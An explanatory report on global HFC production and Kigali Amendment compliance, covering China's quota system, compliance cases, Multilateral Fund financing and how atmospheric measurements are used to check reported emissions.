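Countries reported producing HFCs equivalent to 1,492 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, and China made 85 per cent of that total. The shares below are calculated from the Ozone Secretariat's data.

| Country | HFC production in 2024 (million tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,261 | 85% |
| United States | 127 | 8% |
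| India | 68 | 5% |
| Japan | 18 | 1% |
| All others | 18 | 1% |

China consumed HFCs equivalent to only 572 million tonnes of CO2, so it exported about 689 million tonnes more than it imported, over half of its output. These net exports equalled about 70 per cent of the HFCs that the rest of the world consumed that year. The comparison is rough, because some of the gas may have been in transit or in storage at the end of the year, and some countries outside the amendment do not report HFCs. Most countries make no HFCs, so China's quota decisions can change refrigerant prices in countries such as Kenya and Brazil.

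### How the baseline left so much room

China's national plan for 2025–2030, published on gov.cn, puts the country's HFC baseline at 1.853 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent for production and 905 million for consumption.

A rough calculation can separate average HFC output in 2020–2022 from the 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline added to it. China's HCFC baseline for production is 29,122 ODP-tonnes, a unit that weights each gas by the damage it does to the ozone layer. One ODP-tonne of HCFC-22 corresponds to about 32,900 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, but one of HCFC-141b, a gas used to make foam, corresponds to only about 6,600. Suppose that HCFC-22 made up two-thirds of the baseline in ODP-tonnes and HCFC-141b the rest:

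29,122 × (2/3 × 32,900 + 1/3 × 6,600) ≈ 703 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent

0.65 × 703 million ≈ 457 million

1,853 million − 457 million ≈ 1,396 million

On that assumption, China produced about 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year in 2020–2022. The same method gives the estimates for consumption.

| Million tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Production | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average in 2020–2022 (estimate) | 1,396 | 603 |
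| 65% of HCFC baseline (estimate) | 457 | 302 |
| Baseline, the limit from 2024 | 1,853 | 905 |
| Reported for 2024 | 1,261 | 572 |
| Unused part of the limit in 2024 | 591 | 333 |

The estimates depend on the assumed mix of HCFCs. If HCFC-22 made up 50 to 80 per cent of the mix, average HFC production was 1.33 to 1.48 billion tonnes, and the freeze allowed China to produce 25 to 39 per cent more than that average. The last two rows of the table do not depend on this assumption. The unused part of China's production limit in 2024 was more than twice the combined production of all other countries.

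The 10 per cent cut in 2029 will lower China's production limit to 1,667 million tonnes, and the 2035 cut will lower it to 1,297 million. If China kept its production and consumption at 2024 levels, it would comply with every limit until 2040, when the production limit falls to 926 million tonnes and the consumption limit to 453 million.

### Did companies produce more to win quota?

Companies may have produced some of the HFCs counted in the baseline to get larger quotas later. *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, an explanatory note from China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment on its draft 2024 quota plan, states that producers had kept the market amply supplied during the baseline years to raise their production quotas. It adds that the ministry wanted to avoid a further surplus.

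The ministry had little reason to invent this, since it reflects poorly on the companies it regulates and on the baseline it had calculated. It had also consulted the industry associations and sent outside auditors to check every HFC producer's 2020–2022 figures. But the note does not estimate how much of the output was extra. Comparing those years with earlier ones would not show this reliably, because demand for cooling was already growing and the pandemic disrupted production and sales.

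Companies had a strong incentive to raise output during the baseline years. Under the draft plan, a company's quota for a gas equals its average output of that gas over those three years. A company that made an extra 3,000 tonnes of HFC-32 in 2021 would get an extra 1,000 tonnes of quota for 2024, and for later years if the ministry kept the same method. It could accept a loss on the extra gas in 2021 if it expected the added quota to be worth more than the loss. Higher output also raised the national baseline, so the government had no obvious reason to stop the increase before 2023.

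The audits confirmed that companies had made the gas, so invented production did not inflate the baseline, but the audits could not show why the companies had made it.

### How a company gets its quota

China had licensed the production of ozone-depleting gases for more than 20 years when it added 18 HFCs to the same system in 2021. Each year the Ministry of Ecology and Environment (生态环境部) sets national totals for production, domestic use and imports, and divides them among companies. Its draft plan for 2024, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, explains how this was to work that year.

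Each producer gets two quotas for each gas. The production quota is the total it may make, and the domestic quota is the part of that total it may sell inside China. To calculate the domestic quota, the ministry divides China's average yearly exports of the gas in 2020–2022 among producers in proportion to their output, regardless of how much each exported, and subtracts each producer's share from its production quota.

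Take a hypothetical company that made 18,000, 20,000 and 22,000 tonnes of HFC-32 in the three baseline years. Its production quota is the average, 20,000 tonnes. If that was a tenth of national output, and China exported an average of 60,000 tonnes of HFC-32 a year, the company's domestic quota is:

20,000 − 0.1 × 60,000 = 14,000 tonnes

The company can sell up to 14,000 tonnes in China and must either export the remaining 6,000 or not produce them. The domestic quotas and the import quota together keep China's consumption below its treaty limit.

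The draft plan allows companies to transfer quota for the same gas to one another, tonne for tonne, at two points during the year. A company can also convert quota for one gas into quota for another, but only when it applies for the coming year. The conversion may not raise its quota for any gas by more than 10 per cent, and its total quota in CO2-equivalent may not increase. The company in the example could add at most 2,000 tonnes of HFC-32. To do so, it would have to give up about 386 tonnes of HFC-125, which has about five times the GWP.

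An American company with HFC allowances, by contrast, can use them for any HFC on the list. The Chinese ministry set a separate quota for each gas because it feared that companies would otherwise switch production suddenly and cause large price swings. As a result, China can run short of a popular gas even when it has plenty of unused quota overall.

HFC-23 has separate rules. Producers can apply for as much quota as they need for permitted uses such as etching computer chips, and they must destroy any by-product HFC-23 they do not sell.

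### Controls on exports and new plants

The 2024 draft required no quota permits from exporters, because the production quotas already limited how much gas they could obtain. The government has since tightened trade controls. Its import and export regulations, in force since 1 May 2025, require companies to hold quota licences to trade in substances on a national control list (生态环境部, *消耗臭氧层物质进出口管理办法*, 2025).

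The government has also restricted new capacity. A notice applying the national plan to Shanghai, issued by the city's environment bureau and other departments, bars companies from building or expanding plants that make HFCs for uses such as refrigerants and foam (上海市生态环境局, *关于贯彻落实《中国履行〈关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书〉国家方案（2025—2030年）》的通知*, 2025). Under the 2024 draft, a plant that started up lawfully after 2022 could obtain quota only from an existing holder. These rules protect the companies that were already producing in 2020–2022, which received quotas based on past output and now face few new competitors.

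China's national plan, published on gov.cn, is like the treaty in setting no cap on HFCs used as raw material, so inspectors have to make sure that gas declared as raw material does not end up in air conditioners. The ministry evidently considers illegal production a real risk, because its 2024 draft denies quota to any producer caught using its HFC equipment to make banned ozone-depleting gases.

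### The quotas for 2024 to 2026

The ministry released the final plan for 2024 on 6 November 2023, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Quota Allocation Plan for HFC in 2024 released*. The plan set total production at 1.853 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, equal to China's treaty limit. *China Establishes HFCs Quota* (2023), from the chemical regulation news service ChemRadar, gives 895 million tonnes for domestic sales by Chinese producers and 100 million for imports. The import figure should probably be 10 million, because the two would then add up to the consumption limit of 905 million. The ministry issued the companies' quotas on 27 January 2024, according to ChemRadar's *Notification on the Issuance of Quotas for the Production, Use, and Import* (2024).

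The ministry planned to allocate less than the national total at the start of 2024. In its explanatory note, it said it would hold back at least some of the allowance that came from the HCFC part of the baseline, to avoid a glut, and release more during the year if industry needed it. Companies' initial quotas were to be based on their 2020–2022 output. On the estimate above, these quotas would have totalled about 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, roughly a quarter less than the treaty allowed.

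The ministry probably left a substantial part of the treaty limit unissued in 2025 as well. CHEAA, the association of China's household appliance makers, reports total HFC production quotas of 797,845 tonnes of gas for 2026, 5,963 tonnes more than in 2025. That puts the 2025 total at 791,882 tonnes. Those gases would need an average GWP of about 2,340 to use up the limit of 1.853 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent. That average is higher than the GWP of R-410A and more than three times that of HFC-32, the main refrigerant in Chinese home air conditioners.

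The increase for 2026 was small, and its effect on the climate total was smaller still. The association lists these changes for individual gases, converted here with the treaty's GWP values:

| Gas | Change in quota, 2025 to 2026 (tonnes) | Change in CO2-equivalent (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a | +3,242 | +4.6 |
| HFC-245fa | +2,918 | +3.0 |
| HFC-32 | +1,171 | +0.8 |
| HFC-143a | −1,255 | −5.6 |
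| HFC-227ea | −517 | −1.7 |
| HFC-152a | −63 | less than −0.1 |

These changes add 5,496 tonnes of gas but only about 1.1 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, less than 0.1 per cent of the treaty limit. Companies appear to have given up quota for high-GWP gases to make more of the gases that customers want. The other 467 tonnes of the increase went to gases not in the table.

### Did the limits hold production down?

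China could have produced 47 per cent more HFCs in 2024 than it reported, and consumed 58 per cent more, without breaking the Kigali Amendment's freeze.

The evidence that China's own quotas restricted supply is stronger, and it comes mainly from prices. CHEAA reports that prices for HFC-32 and other HFCs rose steadily in 2024 and 2025 as supplies tightened and manufacturers' costs increased. It describes the higher quotas for 2026 as an attempt to ease the shortage. CHEAA represents appliance makers, who buy refrigerant and want lower prices, so it has an interest in blaming a lack of quota. But a shortage would be surprising if producers could have used the whole treaty limit, given how much gas they had recently been able to make.

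Part of the price rise may have been a recovery from low prices in the baseline years, when producers oversupplied the market to win quota. Once the ministry had fixed the quotas, producers no longer had a reason to oversupply, and some would have cut output even without a limit. Prices would also have risen if demand for air conditioners had grown faster than expected.

The reported volumes suggest that the shortage did not affect every gas. China's production in 2024 was about 5 to 15 per cent below its estimated 2020–2022 average, on which the companies' quotas were based. If those estimates are right, companies left some of their quota unused even as prices rose. This is consistent with China setting a separate quota for each gas. Demand for HFC-32 could have reached the quota while producers of other gases had quota to spare, and the 10 per cent rule kept them from converting much of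 it.

The Ozone Secretariat's figure for consumption in 2024 is also about a quarter below the 769 million tonnes that HVAC&R News gave for 2023. If the two figures are comparable, consumption fell sharply in the first year of quotas. Some of the fall may be temporary, because Chinese buyers knew that controls were coming and had reason to stock up in 2023, which would have raised consumption that year and lowered it the next. The 2025 figures would help to show whether the fall lasted, but China was among the 62 parties that had not yet reported for 2025 by 28 August 2026, a month before the deadline.

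### Why emissions could rise while consumption fell

Emissions may not have fallen despite a drop in consumption of this size, because equipment filled in earlier years keeps leaking, and China added a lot of this equipment before the freeze.

Suppose the equipment in a country holds HFCs equivalent to 4,000 million tonnes of CO2 at the start of 2023, and a tenth of the stock leaks each year. The starting stock and leak rate are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for China. In 2023, 400 million tonnes leak out and the country consumes 769 million tonnes, as China did, so the stock grows to 4,369 million. In 2024, 437 million tonnes leak out and consumption drops to 572 million, so the stock grows to 4,504 million. In 2025, emissions reach 450 million. Consumption has fallen by a quarter, but emissions have risen by an eighth over two years and will keep rising until leaks exceed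 consumption.

China exports many air conditioners filled with HFCs, which count toward its own consumption but leak abroad. Lower Chinese consumption can therefore reduce later emissions in Indonesia or Brazil without changing emissions in China.

The ministry has begun to address the gas already in equipment through a circular that took effect on 1 March 2026. IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* describes rules that cover everything from production and servicing to the recovery and disposal of gas from scrapped equipment. If companies follow them, emissions could start to fall earlier than under quotas alone. Scientists have to measure the gases in the air to find out whether that is happening, because it won't be visible in consumption figures.

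## Are other countries meeting their limits, and is there money for the next cuts?

Nearly every country with an HFC limit reported consumption below it for 2024. Developed countries had made large cuts, while most developing countries had baselines well above what they consumed. The few remaining breaches involve small amounts of gas. In November 2026 governments agreed on a $695 million budget to help developing countries from 2027 to 2029, a little over half of the lowest estimate of what they need.

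### Developed countries after the 2024 cut

The limit for most developed countries fell from 90 to 60 per cent of baseline in 2024. As a group, they reported consumption of 302 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent that year, or 47 per cent of their combined baseline, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Several of the larger countries have already reported for 2025.

| Party | Consumption in 2025 (million tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Share of baseline | Limit in 2025 |
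|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 33.1 | 20% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3 | 21% | 60% |
| Japan | 22.7 | 32% | 60% |
| Australia | 4.4 | 41% | 60% |
| Canada | 8.3 | 46% | 60% |
| Russia | 30.9 | 63% | 65% |

The limit for all of them drops to 30 per cent in 2029. The EU, which has stricter quotas of its own, and the UK already report consumption within that limit, though these figures exclude smuggled gas. Canada would have to cut its consumption by about a third and Russia by about half.

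Tajikistan, which follows the slightly looser schedule for five former Soviet countries, exceeded its limit by 8 per cent in 2023, when it consumed 457,613 tonnes, and consumed almost the same amount in 2024, according to the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). The parties asked it to submit a plan by March 2026 to correct this, but it had not done so by July. Its limit fell by almost a third in 2025, so it now has to cut consumption by more than a third to comply.

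### Developing countries after the freeze

Developing countries reported consumption of 1,247 million tonnes for 2024, 20 per cent below their combined baseline of 1,563 million. The combined figure is a poor guide to most of them, because China's unused allowance alone was larger than the whole gap. The other countries consumed 675 million tonnes, above their combined baselines of 658 million. This excess isn't evidence of a collective breach, because the consumption figure almost certainly includes India and other Group 2 countries, which have no baselines yet.

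The 2025 data allow a fairer comparison. By 28 August 2026, 104 developing countries, not including China or India, had reported. Those with baselines consumed about 231 million tonnes, 36 per cent below their combined limit of 360 million. Mexico was 47 per cent below its limit, Indonesia 34 per cent and Brazil 22 per cent. Nigeria was only 0.25 per cent below, so it will have to reduce its consumption to meet the 10 per cent cut in 2029.

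### How many countries exceeded the freeze?

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) reports that 14 of the 122 countries with data were above baseline. The EIA, a campaign group, used each country's latest figures, some of them from 2023, before the freeze began.

The records of the Implementation Committee and the Ozone Secretariat show 12 developing countries whose first figures for 2024 were above their HFC limits. Seven have since shown that they complied. Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Uganda and Zambia corrected their consumption data, while Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco obtained revised baselines. Five cases remained open in August 2026.

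| Country | Limit (tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Consumption in 2024 | Excess | Consumption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 399,935 | 1,773,126 | 343% | 1,571,571 |
| Cabo Verde | 38,791 | 108,546 | 180% | 32,031 |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 25,280 | 45,975 | 82% | 17,599 |
| Saint Lucia | 83,735 | 104,747 | 25% | Not yet reported |
| Guinea | 1,798,954 | 1,836,016 | 2% | 1,762,443 |

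Together, these countries exceeded their limits by about 1.5 million tonnes, or 0.1 per cent of world consumption, and Mali accounted for nine-tenths of the excess. Mongolia and Samoa also reported consumption above their limits for 2025 and had not yet explained why.

Some of the corrections were large. Mozambique lowered its 2024 figure from 1,184,182 to 652,110 tonnes, which put it half a per cent below its limit. Zambia explained that it had counted some refrigerant blends twice, once as blends and again as their component gases. It checked the new figure against the revenue authority's import records and national statistics agency data. Small ozone offices could plausibly make such mistakes, but a country above its limit has more reason to look for errors that raised its figure than for errors that lowered it.

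Belize, however, asked for a lower limit after finding that a unit-conversion error had inflated its reported HFC consumption for 2021 about tenfold. Its requested baseline was 67 per cent below the old one.

### From excess to decision: Saint Vincent and the Grenadines

The Caribbean country of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines exceeded its 2024 limit by the equivalent of about five tonnes of R-404A. The government offered to return to compliance by 2035. In November 2025 the parties declared the country in breach, rejected that date as too late and asked for a new plan.

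The government had already restricted imports in January 2025, and the country's consumption that year was well within the limit. But technicians then struggled to get enough gas to service existing equipment, so the government raised the import quota again in January 2026. In June it submitted a revised plan to return to compliance by 2027. Judging by the plan, the country could exceed its limit again in 2026. The Implementation Committee welcomed the plan in July and sent a draft decision to the parties for their November meeting, without proposing a penalty.

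The parties will not judge neighbouring Saint Lucia's compliance until they have its 2026 data, under a 2023 decision on countries whose baselines the pandemic affected.

Mali, the first country to ratify the amendment, says its baseline is wrong. Its licensing system was not fully working in 2020–2022, and a later survey found far more HFC use than it had reported. Mali asked to raise its baseline by 273.5 per cent, to about 1.49 million tonnes. The committee found signed declarations from importers insufficient and asked for more documents by mid-September. Even the higher baseline would not bring Mali into compliance, because its reported consumption exceeded that amount in both 2024 and 2025.

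Five of the committee's ten seats were still unfilled in July 2026, and two Eastern European countries were competing for one of them. The Ozone Secretariat warned that the parties might have to hold the first vote in the Protocol's history, but they agreed on the members by consensus.

### India, the Gulf states and the exemption for hot countries

India, the Gulf states and the rest of Group 2 have no HFC limit to meet until 2028, and their baselines will not be final until they have reported for 2026. For 2025, Saudi Arabia reported consumption of 30.1 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, Pakistan 12.5 million, Kuwait 3.8 million, Bahrain 2.0 million and Oman 1.8 million. India and the United Arab Emirates had not reported by late August. Saudi Arabia's consumption was 880 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per resident, compared with 268 in Brazil and 49 in Pakistan.

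The freeze will probably set Saudi Arabia's HFC limit well above its 2025 consumption. The country's HFC baseline includes 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline, which is 1,468.7 ODP-tonnes. If HCFC-22 made up between two-thirds and all of the HCFC baseline, and HCFC-141b the rest, that share would add 23 to 31 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. If HFC consumption in 2025 was typical of the three reference years, the limit would be 53 to 62 million tonnes, roughly twice that year's consumption.

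The four-year exemption for countries with very hot climates covers three kinds of air conditioner: multi-split systems (one outdoor unit serving several indoor ones), ducted split systems, and self-contained ducted units for commercial buildings. No country had made full use of it by the end of 2025, according to IIR.

The most likely reason is that few countries needed the exemption. The hot countries in Group 2 have no limit yet, and many of those in Group 1 are far below theirs. Egypt's consumption in 2025 was 43 per cent below its limit and Niger's was 55 per cent below. To use the exemption, a government would also need to know how much gas goes into each type of air conditioner. That would be difficult for a country like Mali, which cannot yet document its total imports.

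### How the Kigali implementation plans work

Developing countries apply for most of their HFC funding through national Kigali implementation plans. A government prepares its plan with a UN agency or the World Bank. The Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund, which has 14 members from developed and developing countries, then decides whether to pay for it. The money arrives in instalments. Armenia, for example, will have its HFC consumption verified before it requests its next instalment.

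The 91 first-stage plans that the Fund had approved by October 2026 generally cover the period up to the 10 per cent cut in 2029. They pay for better licensing and quota systems, training technicians and, in some countries, converting factories. Five earlier factory projects replaced HFC-134a in refrigerators with isobutane or propane, which improved the refrigerators' energy efficiency by more than 10 per cent.

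Most of the plans do not require countries to cut HFC use this decade. Of the 73 plans approved by December 2025, 61 allow more consumption in 2029 than the country's average in 2020–2022, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. The table compares targets from plans submitted that month with the latest consumption data.

| Country | Average in 2020–2022 (thousand tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Reported for 2025 | Proposed target for 2029 |
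|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 8,678 | 9,513 | 11,822 |
| Angola | 3,537 | 1,228 | 3,490 |
| Serbia | 3,082 | 2,999 | 2,936 |
| Fiji | 321 | 244 | 399 |
| Botswana | 155 | 382 | 331 |
| Mongolia | 29 | 68 | 52 |

South Africa could increase its consumption by 24 per cent from 2025 and still meet its target, while Mongolia would have to cut its consumption by 24 per cent.

The targets are loose mainly because each developing country's HFC baseline includes 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline. By 2020–2022, these countries' HCFC consumption had fallen to an average of about 41 per cent of their HCFC baseline, so many had less HCFC use left to replace than the formula allowed for.

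A plan with a loose target can still avoid emissions if HFC use would otherwise have grown faster, so any estimate of the emissions avoided depends on the growth forecast. The 11 Group 1 plans submitted in December 2025 all included forecasts of significant growth, mostly 3 to 6 per cent a year, although five of those countries consumed less in 2024 than their 2020–2022 average.

### Is $695 million enough?

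Governments set the Multilateral Fund's budget every three years. For 2027–2029 they agreed on $695 million, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier budgets, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

The parties asked their technical experts, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, to estimate how much money the Multilateral Fund would need. The panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) covers HFCs, the remaining HCFC phase-out, energy efficiency and the running of national ozone offices. The panel's latest estimate was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, AllAfrica (2026) reports. The fund's 2024–2026 budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press (2026).

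| Comparison | Million dollars | $695 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated need for 2027–2029, high | 1,692 | 41% |
| Estimated need for 2027–2029, low | 1,230 | 57% |
| Total budget for 2024–2026 | 965 | 72% |
| 2024–2026 budget minus the $335 million carried over | 630 | 110% |

The new budget is 28 per cent smaller than the last one, which was $965 million. The $360 million in new contributions is 63 per cent less than that total, but this comparison could exaggerate the drop because some of the earlier budget may also have been carried over.

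The argument that this is a shortfall rests on the expert panel's estimate. The Fund also has to help countries finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030, which leaves less for HFCs. Delaying projects would add to the $1.1–1.3 billion the panel expects countries to need in 2030–2032, and equipment installed in the meantime could need HFCs for many years. The Environmental Investigation Agency also points out that the Fund's HFC projects cost only about $6 per tonne of CO2-equivalent.

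The Secretariat calls the new budget adequate and an efficient use of unspent funds. If all of the $335 million came from the 2024–2026 budget, the Fund used about $630 million in that period and could spend 10 per cent more in the next. Its recent pace of approvals implies similar spending. The Executive Committee approved just over $111 million of projects at its 98th meeting, and two such meetings a year would use about $666 million over three years. This suggests that a lack of approved projects has recently limited the Fund's spending more than a lack of money. The Environmental Investigation Agency also noticed the underspending, but it wanted the Fund to approve more projects.

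The $695 million is probably enough for most countries to meet the 2029 limit, because they already consume much less than it allows. The money is less likely to cover deeper cuts. Countries such as Mongolia and Nigeria, which are above or almost at their limits, are most at risk of a breach. They need working quota systems and affordable substitutes before 2029.

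## How do air measurements check reported emissions?

Scientists can use air measurements to check countries' HFC figures without relying on their paperwork. Because HFCs are synthetic, scientists can use the amount in the air, and how fast it changes, to estimate how much people have released. This is called a "top-down" estimate. A "bottom-up" estimate, such as a national inventory, is calculated from what is known about production, equipment and leaks.

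For a long-lived gas such as HFC-23, the top-down method estimates global emissions to within about 5 per cent. It is much less precise about which country released the gas, and it cannot identify a factory.

### The global sum, worked for HFC-23

If the amount of a gas in the air rises by 12 kilotonnes in a year, and chemical reactions destroy another 2 kilotonnes in that year, then 14 kilotonnes must have entered the air:

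Emissions = yearly rise + amount destroyed during the year

Stations measure a gas's concentration in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of molecules of the gas in every trillion molecules of air. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules), so 1 ppt of any gas is about 1.77 × 10⁸ moles. A mole of HFC-23 weighs 70 grams, so 1 ppt of HFC-23 weighs about 12.4 kilotonnes.

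The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel supplies the measurements. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) gives the average concentration of HFC-23 in 2023 as 36.8 ppt, a rise of 0.97 ppt in a year. The slides that Montzka and colleagues presented with the report list a lifetime of 228 years for the gas, so about 1/228 of it breaks down each year.

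Rise: 0.97 × 12.4 ≈ 12.0 kilotonnes

Destroyed: 36.8 ÷ 228 × 12.4 ≈ 2.0 kilotonnes

Emissions: 12.0 + 2.0 = 14.0 kilotonnes

The panel's own estimate, from a fuller model, is 14.2 ± 0.7 kilotonnes. *Emissions of the powerful greenhouse gas HFC-23 suggest significant under-reporting* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure of 14.0 ± 0.9 kilotonnes, but it uses measurements from the same network of stations, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

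The largest of three possible errors in the short calculation comes from the rise in concentration, which is uncertain by 0.04 ppt, or 0.5 kilotonnes. The concentration itself is uncertain by about 2.4 per cent, and a calibration error of that size would change the total by 0.3 kilotonnes. Using a lifetime of 200 years instead of 228 would also add only 0.3 kilotonnes, because so little HFC-23 breaks down in any one year.

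Lifetimes matter much more for gases that break down quickly. Except for HFC-23, the lifetimes below come from the loss rates in Western, Rigby and colleagues (2025), *Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases*, and the emissions come from De Longueville, Melo and colleagues (2026), *European HFC emissions evaluated with multiple atmospheric inverse models*. The HFC-23 emissions figure is the panel's estimate converted to CO2-equivalent.

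| Gas | Lifetime (years) | Share destroyed each year | World emissions in 2023 (million tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-32 | 5 | 19% | 68 ± 9 | 13% |
| HFC-134a | 14 | 7% | 344 ± 40 | 12% |
| HFC-125 | 32 | 3% | 352 ± 25 | 7% |
| HFC-143a | 50 | 2% | 163 ± 14 | 9% |
| HFC-23 | 228 | 0.4% | 176 ± 9 | 5% |

Estimates for the long-lived gases are generally more precise. HFC-143a is a slight exception, because calibration and measurement errors also differ from gas to gas.

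### Stations, flasks and a satellite

Most of these numbers are based on measurements by the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), a research network whose predecessor began measuring in 1978. For global estimates, Western and colleagues use seven of its stations, which range from Svalbard to Tasmania and sit on coasts, islands and a Swiss mountain pass. Instruments there typically analyse an air sample every hour or two. Scientists at Cape Grim in Tasmania have stored tanks of clean air since 1978, and later researchers have used them to measure gases that nobody could detect when the air was collected.

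Even remote stations sometimes receive polluted air, so the network filters its readings before using them for a global estimate. For each day, a program fits a curve through the lowest daily readings over 121 days and discards readings too far from the clean-air level. It repeats this process on the remaining readings, then averages those it keeps by month. The filter can be unreliable after an instrument has been out of service or at sites with monsoon winds.

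The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a second global network, which relies largely on flasks that staff fill with air at the sites and send to a laboratory in Colorado. NOAA also samples air downwind of American sources, and EPA has compared its bottom-up national inventory with the results, according to Meteorological Technology International.

Having two networks helps expose calibration errors. Their methane scales agree to within about 0.1 per cent, but their scales for dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, differ by about 10 per cent. That difference and the networks' separate sites in the northern tropics seem to explain why their emission estimates for the solvent disagree.

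The Canadian satellite SCISAT provides a check on HFC-23 that does not use surface stations. It carries an instrument that measures how gases absorb sunlight passing through the atmosphere. Between 2012 and 2024, it measured an average rise in HFC-23 of 1.03 ppt a year at altitudes of roughly 9.5 to 15.5 kilometres over the tropics and subtropics. AGAGE measured a rise of 1.07 ppt a year at the surface, so the rise is very unlikely to be the result of a fault in the ground instruments.

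The difference in a gas's concentration between the hemispheres provides another check. Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a gas released mainly in the north is more concentrated there. For HFC-23, this difference fell by 19 per cent, from 1.40 ppt in 2019 to 1.13 ppt in 2023. The panel's estimate of world emissions fell by a similar 16 per cent from its 2018–2019 average.

### What the 12-box model adds

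The hand calculation treats the atmosphere as a single, well-mixed container, but gas released in Europe takes months to reach Australia and years to spread through the stratosphere. Sunlight and temperature also affect how fast it breaks down. AGAGE's model therefore divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes, with four bands of latitude and three layers of altitude. It calculates how much gas moves between boxes and how much is lost in each one, in steps of two days.

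Scientists then work backwards from concentrations to emissions, a procedure called inversion:

1. They take a starting estimate of emissions, usually from an inventory, and use the model to predict the concentration in each surface box every month.
2. They add one kilotonne of emissions to each surface box in turn and record how the predicted concentrations change.
3. They calculate which emissions best match the measured concentrations, given the errors in the measurements and how fast emissions could plausibly grow or shrink.

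The starting estimate, or "prior", could bias the result towards the inventory scientists want to check. AGAGE's method reduces this risk by using the prior to constrain the growth of emissions rather than their level. If an inventory is wrong by a constant amount, the error has little effect on the final estimate.

The model uses the same winds every year, which can produce false rises and falls in the estimated emissions. Western and colleagues also treat the latest two years or so as preliminary, because instruments may still need recalibration. The panel's estimates for HFC-23 were 14.4 kilotonnes in 2022 and 14.2 in 2023, a difference too small to show that emissions fell.

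Anyone can repeat the full calculation. The model's code is public, and AGAGE released the emissions and concentration data again in February 2026 as *Global Emissions and Abundances of Chemically and Radiatively Important Trace Gases*.

### From a pollution peak to a source area

To find out where a gas comes from, scientists need the polluted readings that the global method discards. The most important station for East Asia is Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju. When the wind blows from an area with large emissions, the concentration at Gosan rises above the clean-air level for hours or days. A computer model of the winds, run backwards from the station, shows where that air had recently been close to the ground. It also calculates how much a tonne released in each area would have raised the reading.

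Take a simplified case in which only two areas, A and B, release a gas. The station records 7 ppt above the clean-air level on Monday and 4.5 ppt on Tuesday. According to the wind model, each kilotonne a year from A adds 2 ppt on Monday and 0.5 ppt on Tuesday, while each kilotonne a year from B adds 0.5 ppt and 1.5 ppt:

Monday: 2A + 0.5B = 7

Tuesday: 0.5A + 1.5B = 4.5

The solution is 3 kilotonnes a year from A and 2 from B. If the wind had crossed only A on both days, the readings would have contained no information about B.

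Real inversions have hundreds of areas and thousands of imperfect readings, so they also need a prior. Suppose the prior for an area is 1 kilotonne a year, give or take 1, and the measurements point to 5, give or take 0.5. Weighting each figure by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives:

(1 × 1 + 4 × 5) ÷ (1 + 4) = 4.2 kilotonnes

If the station rarely receives air from the area, the measurements might still give an estimate of 5 kilotonnes, but with an uncertainty of 3. The same formula then gives 1.4 kilotonnes, close to the prior. A country's under-reporting could therefore go undetected if few stations are downwind of it and the prior comes from its own reports.

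Scientists test how much such choices matter by running the same measurements through several models. Adam and colleagues ran the Gosan data through three models with different winds, clean-air levels and priors. All three gave HFC-23 emissions from eastern China well above what the whole country had reported. The panel puts these emissions at 5.6 ± 0.7 kilotonnes in 2023. Measurements from Guangzhou, in southern China, gave 6.7 ± 3.1 kilotonnes for mid-2021 to mid-2023, which is consistent but much less precise.

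The biggest weakness of air measurements is their coverage. Regional estimates accounted for only 43 ± 10 per cent of the world's HFC-23 emissions in 2023. No regional estimates were available after 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, all of which reported generating the gas. The Gosan station does not detect all of China's emissions, and scientists do not know what share it misses.

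Even where coverage is good, the method cannot trace emissions to a particular plant. The areas in an inversion are much larger than a factory, and the European models assume constant emissions throughout the year. If a plant vented HFC-23 for a few days, the release could go undetected or be attributed to the wrong area. Air measurements also cannot show whether a plant falsified its records or had a leak its operators had not noticed.

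### CFC-11: a banned gas that came back

The best-known success of this method involved CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas once common in insulating foam. The parties had agreed to end its production for such uses worldwide by 2010. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking, but emissions should have slowly declined.

In May 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that the concentration of CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. About 2 per cent of the CFC-11 in the air breaks down each year, so the slower fall meant that more was being released. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13 kilotonnes, or a quarter. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Faster leakage from old foam could not plausibly explain such a sudden change, so someone was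 probably making the gas again.

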